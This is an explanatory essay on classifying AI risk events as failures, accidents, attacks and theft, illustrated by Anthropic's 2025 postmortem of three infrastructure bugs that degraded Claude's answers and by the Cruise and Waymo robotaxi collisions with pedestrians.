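# Categories of AI security risk: failures, accidents, attacks and theft

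## Security as freedom from critical events, and four kinds of event

Security, in the broad sense, is freedom from critical events. A critical event is one so harmful that a system counts as secure only if the event does not occur. The cause does not matter. A hospital that loses its patient records has suffered a critical event, whether it lost them to a burst pipe or an extortionist.

A common scheme sorts critical events in artificial intelligence (AI) into four categories: system failures, accidents, malicious attacks, and theft of models or data. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a proposed taxonomy of AI security incidents, distinguishes the model, a mathematical construct, from the larger system that contains it. It follows the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in making this distinction. A chatbot service and a driverless car are both systems in this sense.

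Whether the four categories overlap matters in practice because an organisation may assign them to different people, for example failures to engineers, attacks to security staff and theft to lawyers. If an event belongs to two categories, the organisation may then count it twice in a risk assessment, or nobody may take responsibility for it.

### The broad sense and the narrow sense

French reliability engineers use wording very close to "freedom from critical events". Faucher (2008), in *Operational reliability*, defines safety as a device's capacity to cause no "critical or catastrophic events" and no harm to people, and measures it as the probability that the system avoids them. The English version of the article puts this definition of "safety" under the heading "Security". The two words are easy to mix up, and the publisher, Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2019), traces both to the Latin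 *securus*. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both.

Political scientists studying foreign policy arrived at a similar idea. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, wrote that security in an objective sense measures "the absence of threats to acquired values", and in a subjective sense the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, reworded this as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", partly so that the definition would count measures like building codes, which make earthquake damage less likely without making earthquakes rarer.

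The two formulas differ on a company that hackers attack every day without success. The company has little security under Wolfers's wording because it faces many threats, but it may have a good deal under Baldwin's because damage remains unlikely. A definition based on critical events agrees with Baldwin's on this point because it depends on whether harm occurs.

Safety engineers also define safety as freedom from something. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical terms, applies the same definition to energy storage systems. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has a definition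 that sounds stricter, freedom from any condition that could cause death, injury or occupational illness, destroy or damage property and equipment, or harm the environment. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same definition among its computer-security terms.

An unfenced pit shows how these definitions differ. Under the military definition, the pit makes a place unsafe even if nobody has fallen in. Under the ISO/IEC definition, whether the place is safe depends on how likely a fall is, how bad it would be, and how much risk people will accept. If security is freedom from critical *events*, the pit matters only when someone falls in.

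None of the safety definitions fits theft well. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, but copying a file damages nothing in the ordinary sense. *System Security*, an entry by Winstead, Chan and Willett in a reference work on systems engineering, adopts an existing definition that fits better. It defines security as freedom from conditions that may lead to the loss of assets with undesired consequences, where an asset is anything of value. Even this definition stretches "loss" a little, because the owner of a stolen model still has the model and has lost only the exclusive use of it.

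Baldwin saw the danger of a definition this wide. If security means protection against threats to everything a state values, he argued, it is almost a synonym for the national interest and "virtually useless" for telling one policy goal from another. The word "critical" narrows the definition only when somebody states which events qualify. The Department of Defense does this with four classes of severity. "Critical" is the second highest and covers, among other things, permanent partial disability, an accident that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million and less than $10 million. Baldwin also asks that any claim of security specify for whom, for which values, how much, and against what threats. Whether an AI service is secure can depend on the "for whom" alone, because a stolen model hurts the company that built it, while a wrong answer about medicines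 hurts a patient.

Computer specialists mostly use "security" more narrowly, to mean protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, chiefly against adversaries. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information; integrity, in a security context, as the absence of unauthorised alterations to the system; and availability as readiness for correct service, for authorised actions only.

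The same trio is at the core of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the international information security standards. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 27000*, a catalogue entry for the draft of the new edition, lists the preservation of all three among the fundamental concepts. People in the field also used earlier editions as a dictionary. IsecT's independent guide to the standards, *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026), reports that the sixth edition, published in 2026, has only 12 definitions, down from dozens, though the official definitions remain available in online databases.

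*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* applies the narrow sense to AI. It counts an event as an AI security incident only if the event affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and results in a harm from a list that includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of intellectual property law. Stealing a copy of a model meets both conditions. If a driverless car misjudges a distance and hits a cyclist without anyone having interfered with it, the collision is a critical event but not a security incident in the narrow sense.

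### What "freedom from" can mean

Calling a system free from critical events may mean only that none has happened so far. This is the easiest version of the claim to check, and the weakest. An event may go undetected, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and perhaps no trace. A system can also have a clean record by chance. If each use carries an independent probability *p* of a critical event, the probability of a clean record over *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100,000 uses, that is about 90 percent if *p* is one in a million, and still about 37 percent if *p* is ten times higher. A clean record of that length is therefore poor evidence that the system has no flaw.

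The speaker may also mean that such an event is improbable, as in the definitions by Baldwin, Faucher and ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC warn that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so they advise standards writers to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The Department of Defense distinguishes two probability levels that people conflate in ordinary speech: "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and "eliminated", which means that the event cannot occur because the hazard is gone. No amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a risk to the "eliminated" level.

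A probability also needs a stated unit, such as per request. Even if the probability of a critical event is one in a million per request, a service that answers a billion requests will have a thousand such events on average.

Cryptographers often make a stricter claim than improbability, that a stated adversary cannot cause the event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the rule to the message he receives and compares the two numbers. If noise on the line has garbled the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ and Bob will notice. But if Eve intercepts the message and rewrites it, she can use the same rule to compute a new checksum, and Bob's comparison will succeed. Alice can prevent this with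 a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve has no practical way to produce a matching code.

The checksum made undetected accidental changes improbable, but it gave no protection against Eve. As Qi and colleagues put it, a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time, so planning for attackers means planning for the worst case. The authentication code does protect against Eve, but only if she lacks the key, as she does in the example. If she bribes Bob, the message is no longer protected, even though the mathematics is still sound. Any claim of security against an attacker therefore needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do.

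Some people want security without any such conditions. Baldwin quotes the American general Jacob Devers: "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Yampolskiy sets a similar standard for AI safety. He writes that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety aims to let no attack past the safety mechanisms. Baldwin replies to Devers that absolute security is unattainable, which leaves the ordinary economic question of how much is enough. That seems right for a whole system. Guarantees without exceptions do exist, but only against a narrower set of adversaries or events, and the exclusions then need as much attention as the guarantee.

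All of these readings can apply to the same system. A company that stores model weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine what a model does) may truthfully report that it knows of no theft in three years. An assessor may put the chance of a theft next year at one in fifty. An engineer may show that an outsider without the encryption key cannot read the files. All three statements can be true, and an agency could still steal the weights tomorrow by recruiting an employee who has the key.

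### Four categories, four questions

A *system failure* occurs when a system does not deliver the service required of it, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone is harmed. Many failures are therefore nowhere near critical. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger.

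An *accident* is an unintended event that causes loss. The Department of Defense uses "mishap" in much the same way, for an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, but it also counts environmental harm from planned events.

An event is a *malicious attack* if the person who caused it acted deliberately and without authorisation, either against an AI system or by means of one. Corrupting a bank's fraud detector is an attack against an AI system. If someone uses a chatbot to write software for breaking into the bank, they have attacked by means of an AI system, and the chatbot's owner may have lost nothing.

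*Theft* is the taking or copying of a model, its data or the secrets behind it. O'Reilly's *Terms and Definitions*, a chapter on the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, gives a definition of "attack" that includes attempts to steal an asset. Under that definition, theft is a kind of attack, and a separate category would count it twice. The case for a separate category is that theft has different consequences. The system can keep working perfectly, and the harm may come months later and somewhere else, when the thief or a buyer uses the model.

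The categories are based on different criteria, so the definitions allow one event to fall under several of them. The table applies the definitions to invented events. Real cases are messier, and some of the table's classifications may not hold for them.

| Event | System failure? | Accident? | Malicious attack? | Theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an update, a pharmacy chatbot gives wrong doses; a pharmacist catches them all | Yes | No, there is no loss | No | No |
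| The same, but one patient takes a wrong dose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A warehouse robot works to specification and injures a worker who steps into its path | Open to dispute | Yes | No | No |
| A prankster takes over a driverless car, which crashes | Yes | Yes, if nobody meant it to crash | Yes | No |
| An intruder copies model weights while the service runs normally | Only if secrecy is part of the required service | No | Yes | Yes |
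| The copying overloads the servers, and a clinic that relies on the model has to turn patients away | Yes | Yes, if nobody meant to cause the outage | Yes | Yes |

The pharmacist in the top row turned a possible accident into a near miss, meaning a critical event could have happened but did not. The episode would appear in a failure log but not in an accident register.

Even accidents and attacks can overlap. An accident is unintended and an attack is deliberate, but "accident" describes the loss and "malicious attack" describes the act. The prankster acted deliberately but did not intend the crash, so the event was both. One could keep the categories separate by ruling that a loss following from a deliberate, unauthorised act is never an accident. That rule is reasonable, but the definitions don't include it.

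### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues provide a finer vocabulary for causes, which helps explain the rows in which an attack is also a failure. It came out of work on terminology that began in 1980. They start from the service a system delivers, which is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A *failure* is the event in which the service stops being correct. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is what investigators judge or suppose to be the cause of an error.

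Suppose a programmer types the wrong conversion factor for children's doses into a hospital's prescribing software. The factor is a fault, and it stays dormant while the hospital treats only adults. When a doctor enters a child's weight, the software uses the factor and stores a wrong number in memory. That number is an error. If a later check rejects it, or nobody ever calls it up, there is no failure. If the number appears on the doctor's screen as a recommended dose, the service has failed. Whether an accident follows depends on what the doctor does next.

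Whether a failure has happened is sometimes a matter of judgement. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a written specification can describe that badly. Software that follows such a specification exactly can still fail, and people may recognise the fault in the specification only from the consequences. This is why people can disagree about whether the robot in the table failed. The same is true of much of what a chatbot does, because nobody has a full list of the answers it ought to give.

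Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight basic viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises inside or outside the system and whether it is in hardware or software. These viewpoints could combine in 256 ways, of which they found 31 likely. One viewpoint is the objective of the people involved. *Malicious* faults come from people who want to do harm by halting the service, getting at confidential information, or modifying the system improperly. These aims threaten availability, confidentiality and integrity respectively. *Non-malicious* faults come from people who don't intend harm. They include unwitting mistakes and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, as when an operator breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow.

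Avižienis and colleagues divide non-malicious faults into accidents and incompetence, and apply the second class to organisations as well as individuals. They write that people who lacked the competence for the job make some very harmful mistakes, and that a complete classification should not conceal this. They expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide who was incompetent. Somebody may therefore be to blame even when nobody intended harm.

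Their account of a break-in is the most relevant to the four categories. An intruder runs an exploit, a piece of software that takes advantage of a weakness. The exploit is a malicious fault from outside the system. The weakness is a non-malicious fault inside it, usually a programmer's mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input, and perhaps years old. The exploit works only if the weakness is already there, so there is often no single answer to whether the cause was malicious. An investigator who stops at the intruder will classify the event as an attack, while one who traces it back to the missing check will classify it as a failure due to poor engineering. Both are right about the cause they name, but the first cause calls for better access controls and policing, and the second for better programming.

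### Safety and security

Many writers on AI use two broader categories, safety and security, instead of the four. Qi and colleagues compare the two on several dimensions. The dimensions that matter most for sorting events are what needs protection and whether anyone assumes an adversary. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world outside it, while security work tries to protect the system itself from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. Security specialists routinely assume an adversary, while safety specialists have mostly studied harm that arises without one. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, distinguishes safety from security by what needs protection: functional safety protects the outside world when the AI application fails, and IT security protects the application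 from its environment. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by whether there is an adversary, separating unintended harm from intentional attack.

The two tests often give the same answer, but they differ when an adversary uses a system to hurt somebody else. Qi and colleagues discuss such a debate over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Critics say that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is too naive to be dangerous, so the jailbreak is not a safety problem. A security specialist can reply that the restriction was a property of the system and somebody broke it, which is a failure whether or not the advice is any good. This reply has some force, because a restriction that fails on a weak model may also fail on a strong one.

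Intent can also be hard to judge. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example of what can follow. If an attack strictly requires malice, these users are not attackers, though the system may behave as badly as if they were.

Some writers treat security as part of safety, and others treat safety as part of security. Lin and colleagues observe that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, however, cites Yampolskiy's description of AI safety as an extreme subset of cybersecurity.

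The choice of words has had practical effects. US makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity explicitly. Legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues see a similar gap in technical reports on language models. In one report from 2023, they counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of them about the security of AI. The phrase "freedom from critical events" covers the objectives of both safety and security, which is its main advantage over either word in its specialist sense.

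### Hazard, threat, vulnerability, likelihood and severity

Risk assessors use a few more terms, which one example can illustrate. A hospital lets an AI assistant send medication orders to a dispensing machine with no pharmacist in between.

That arrangement is a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm. The harm need not be intended, since the assistant may get a dose wrong. A former employee with a grudge and the means to act on it is a *threat*, a possible cause of harm to the system. (Baldwin uses the word more widely, to include earthquakes and epidemics.) The employee's password, which the hospital never cancelled, is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that a threat can exploit. *Likelihood* is the chance that a wrong order reaches a patient within a stated period, whether by mistake or by attack. *Severity* is how bad the result would be, from a day of nausea to death.

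Cancelling the password removes the vulnerability but not the hazard. Putting a pharmacist back between the assistant and the machine reduces the risk of both deliberate harm by someone with a grudge and an honest mistake.

*Risk* combines likelihood with severity. The Department of Defense rates it on a grid with six levels of probability and four of severity. The grid gives a "medium" rating both to an improbable mishap that could kill someone and to an injury that makes someone miss a day of work and is likely to happen sometime in the life of the equipment, though most hospitals would treat the two differently.

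## A system failure: the faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic reported no attacker, injury or damage.

Anthropic conceded that it had fallen short of its own aim for Claude, although whether a chatbot has failed is often open to dispute. The company aims to give users the same quality whichever machine handles their request. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and offers it directly and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

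### Three bugs

From August 5, the first bug sent some ordinary, short requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming option that would let Sonnet 4, one of its models, take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The fault was in the routing logic, the error was a request on the wrong server, and the failure was a worse answer. Anthropic does not explain why these servers handled short requests badly.

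At first the bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way they spread requests over servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The share was smaller on the cloud platforms, where it peaked at 0.18 percent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

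About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. That is much higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because one person sends many messages. If each message had independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have had about a one-in-three chance of hitting the bug at least once. But the messages were not independent, because Anthropic's "sticky" routing tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

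The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits. Because of this error, users saw a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, or code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two larger models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

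The third bug goes back to an earlier problem with how the servers choose tokens. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's servers discard the unlikely ones, so they first have to find the most probable. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes lost the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps of the computation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. On August 26, 2025, the engineers deployed rewritten code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed.

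The workaround had been hiding a different bug. The servers used approximate top-k, a method that finds the most probable tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least probable. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The fault lay dormant until the workaround was removed. It then produced an error, a list of candidate tokens without the most probable one, and users of the small model Haiku 3.5 got worse answers. Anthropic thinks some users of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 may have had the same problem. It did not say what share of requests the second or third bug affected.

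Avižienis and colleagues observe that nearly every system contains some unplanned redundancy, which can stop an error from becoming a failure just as planned redundancy does. The workaround had protected against the compiler bug in this way, but engineers had written it for another purpose and had no reason to keep it once that purpose was gone.

### Why detection took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on September 4. On September 9, five weeks after the bug began, Anthropic described it publicly in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

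Users' complaints alone were weak evidence that Claude's answers had become worse. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison reported an early notice from Anthropic about 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1. He thought it was worth reporting because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

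Before a release, Anthropic's engineers run benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), make spot checks, and try the change on a small group. Anthropic says these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains where such noise comes from and how to reduce it. The paper studies changes that make models cheaper to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. The same model can therefore give different answers depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time, so a small change in a benchmark score may be only noise.

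Suppose the old version of a service answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 480. If an engineer treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point drop could easily be chance. But both versions answered the same questions, so Kübler and colleagues use only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Say there are 100 of these, and the old version was right on 60 and the new one on 40. If the new version were no worse, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss, and 100 tosses give 60 or more heads only about 3 percent of the time. The same data are therefore fairly good evidence of a decline. With this method, a refinement of a test from 1947, they could attribute drops as small as 0.3 percent to real degradation.

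The routing bug would have been hard to detect in its first weeks, even with a good test. If it had made every answer it affected wrong, the score of a model that is normally right half the time would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. Assuming that two runs disagree on a tenth of the questions, as in the example, an engineer would need about 17,000 questions for an even chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and about 85,000 if they treated the two runs' scores as independent. The questions would also have to pass through the faulty router. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

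Other obstacles were specific to this case. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, so they could not examine many of the bad answers. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance.

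### Silent degradation

Throughout, the service mostly looked healthy. It accepted requests and returned answers, but some of the answers were bad. This is often called silent degradation. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a *content* failure, because the output is wrong rather than late; an *unsignaled* one, because no warning reaches the user; and an *inconsistent* one, because some users still get correct service. They use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers nothing.

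Ordinary software can fail like this too, but such failures are harder to notice in language models. Their answers vary even when nothing is wrong, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Stray Thai characters are easy to detect, and Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change, but slightly worse advice is harder to detect automatically.

Availability figures miss such failures because of how companies define availability. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), a request counts against availability only if it returns a 500 error code, which indicates a fault on the server's side, so a bad answer counts as a success. Customers get a 10 percent credit when monthly uptime falls below 99.9 percent. If AWS had counted every misrouted Sonnet 4 request as an error, and the peak share of 0.18 percent had lasted a whole month, a customer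 who used only that model would have had 99.82 percent uptime and qualified for the credit.

Google's terms for its Gemini models have the same gap. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* defines downtime as more than 5 percent of requests returning server errors for at least five minutes. Some customers are also guaranteed a speed in tokens per second, but neither standard covers the quality of the answers.

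Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in 2026, when three separate changes made Claude Code worse at various times between March 4 and April 20. Again, the company's tests did not reproduce the problem at first, and users' reports led engineers to the causes. This time the problem did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. One cause was a deliberate choice. Engineers had lowered the tool's default level of reasoning to make it respond faster, and later decided that this was the wrong trade-off. Avižienis and colleagues count such choices as faults too, and note that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

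Uptime figures capture little of this degradation, as the one for that spring shows. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page of June 10, 2026, that Claude Code's uptime over the previous 90 days was 99.02 percent, or about 21 hours of downtime. For about a month of that period, at least one of the three changes was in effect.

OpenAI had a milder case with Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated a rise in complaints even though its main product metrics showed nothing wrong. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it found several small problems, including a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users can therefore be right that a fault exists but misjudge its size.

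### Was it a critical event?

The faults probably did no serious harm to most of Claude's users. A programmer who receives broken code will usually run it, see the error and ask again. Most of the bad answers seem to be minor failures, the lowest grade of severity that Avižienis and colleagues define.

The total loss is harder to classify. If 20,000 programmers each lost an hour worth $50, their combined loss was $1 million, the minimum for the US Department of Defense's "critical" severity class. Anthropic published no estimate of this kind. To judge whether such an event is critical, an assessor must first decide whether to count thousands of small losses as one large loss.

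It seems better to reserve the word "accident" for unintended injury, damage or substantial financial loss. The hours lost here were also unintended, but if wasted time counted, nearly every failure would be an accident and the category would be of little use. Under the narrower definition, the Claude case was a failure without any known accident.

The same faults could be critical in a system that gives medical advice. Suppose a hospital had sent the service 10,000 questions about doses while 0.8 percent of requests were going to the wrong server. About 80 of the questions would have been misrouted. If one in twenty of those answers contained a wrong dose, there would be four wrong doses, and a nurse might catch all of them or none. A nurse would be more likely to notice a stray Thai word than a wrong digit. The compiler bug could in principle produce a wrong digit, because it could remove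 the most probable token and leave the next most probable. One such answer could kill a patient, and most people would call that a critical event, even though the same fault wasted only an hour of a programmer's time.

When a model controls machinery, there may be nobody to read its output before it takes effect, so crude errors are often less dangerous than subtle ones. The controller rejects a command with a syntax error and the machine stops, but it carries out a valid command that sets the wrong speed. Engineers try to make some systems fail only by stopping, which Avižienis and colleagues call *fail-halt*. Stopping is safe for a factory press but not for a ventilator. A language model does not fail this way by itself, so the builder has to add a separate check, such as a fixed limit on speed or dose that the model cannot override. When a check stops the machine, the downtime also exposes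 some of the model's bad output, though wrong values within the limits still get through.

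## An accident: two robotaxi collisions

The bugs in Claude mostly wasted people's time, but a bad output from software that drives a car can injure somebody within a second. Federal agencies have investigated two collisions involving robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. In each case, an empty car hit a pedestrian who had suddenly entered its path. In the first collision, in San Francisco in 2023, a software failure almost certainly made the victim's injuries worse. The second, in Santa Monica in 2026, may not have involved any failure.

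### San Francisco, October 2, 2023

The first robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, cautioned that the copy is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, examined the same material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and reached harsher conclusions.

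At about 9:30 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver, who fled the scene, hit her without braking. The car carried her on its hood and roof and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

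| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and a turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
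| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning unevenly and begins to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

After the impact, the software determined which side of the car had hit something from the positions of objects tracked just before. At that moment the lidar, the laser sensors it relied on for this, detected little of the woman except a raised leg. The tracking data were poor, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rule after a side impact of this kind was to stop in the outermost lane.

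The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop and the car moved off again. One of its side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped early only because her body held back the wheels enough for the software to detect a problem with the car's movement. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

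### Which part was a failure

The robotaxi had nothing to do with the first impact. Even if its software had worked perfectly from then on, there would still have been an accident, and a human driver would have been the immediate cause.

It is open to dispute whether the second impact was avoidable. Cruise's consultants at Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. They estimated that a driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a person landing in the lane, and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake. She landed only 0.78 seconds before the impact. They also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had ordered braking by the time she landed. Koopman takes this as evidence that the collision was physically avoidable. That is correct, but the software would have had to react the instant she landed or slow the car beforehand.

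The robotaxi had some reason to slow down before it hit the woman. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software made predictions for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it used them only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. The robotaxi did not slow down then, or when the Nissan hit her in full view of its cameras. Koopman adds that the robotaxi may have broken a California rule earlier by accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk. He also points out that even if it had braked too late to miss her, braking sooner than it did could have reduced the force of the impact.

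Whether this part was a failure depends on the service required of a robotaxi. The car probably met the lenient standard of an ordinary driver. But the industry often argues that robotaxis will be safer than people because they have better sensors and faster reactions, and the car did badly by that standard. Koopman complains that Exponent switches between standards, excusing the car at one point because no human could have reacted in time and at another because its software could not have known what it was driving over.

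The dragging is a much clearer failure. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise described the unwanted pullover as a defect in all 950 copies of its driverless software and said that with an updated version the car would have stayed where it was. Exponent also accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Yet Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. "Fault" has a narrow meaning here, and the program ran as its engineers had written it. In the broader terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the weak method of locating an impact was a fault, the record of a side collision was an error, and the car's movement was the failure. Koopman calls such shortcomings "functional insufficiencies", a term from an international standard for road vehicles, to distinguish them from defects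 in implementation. An assessor who takes "no faults found" to mean that nothing failed would miss the investigation's most important finding.

### The recall and the penalties

The recall dealt with the software, while the fines were for what Cruise told regulators afterwards. On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless operations in the state. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) has two grounds: that the cars were not safe for public operation, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's employees maintained that they had meant to show the full video but that internet trouble had interfered.

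The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report* also lists a $112,500 fine from the state's utilities commission and a $500,000 criminal fine. In a deal that defers prosecution, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. By the time NHTSA closed its own investigation with its *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had gone out of business.

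### Santa Monica, January 23, 2026

The second collision did much less harm. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the main public account. At about 8:30 a.m., a robotaxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school. It turned a corner and drove past a line of waiting cars at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

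Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph. According to a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. The Robot Report noted after the crash that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

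A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only braking and leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. A rough calculation suggests the speed mattered. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (289 − 36), which is the square of about 15.9. A car going 15 mph that began braking just as hard at the same distance from the girl would therefore have stopped before reaching her.

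The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local outlet Santa Monica Next, argues that the robotaxi was probably speeding moments before the crash. This is plausible but not certain, since the car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating when it left the zone.

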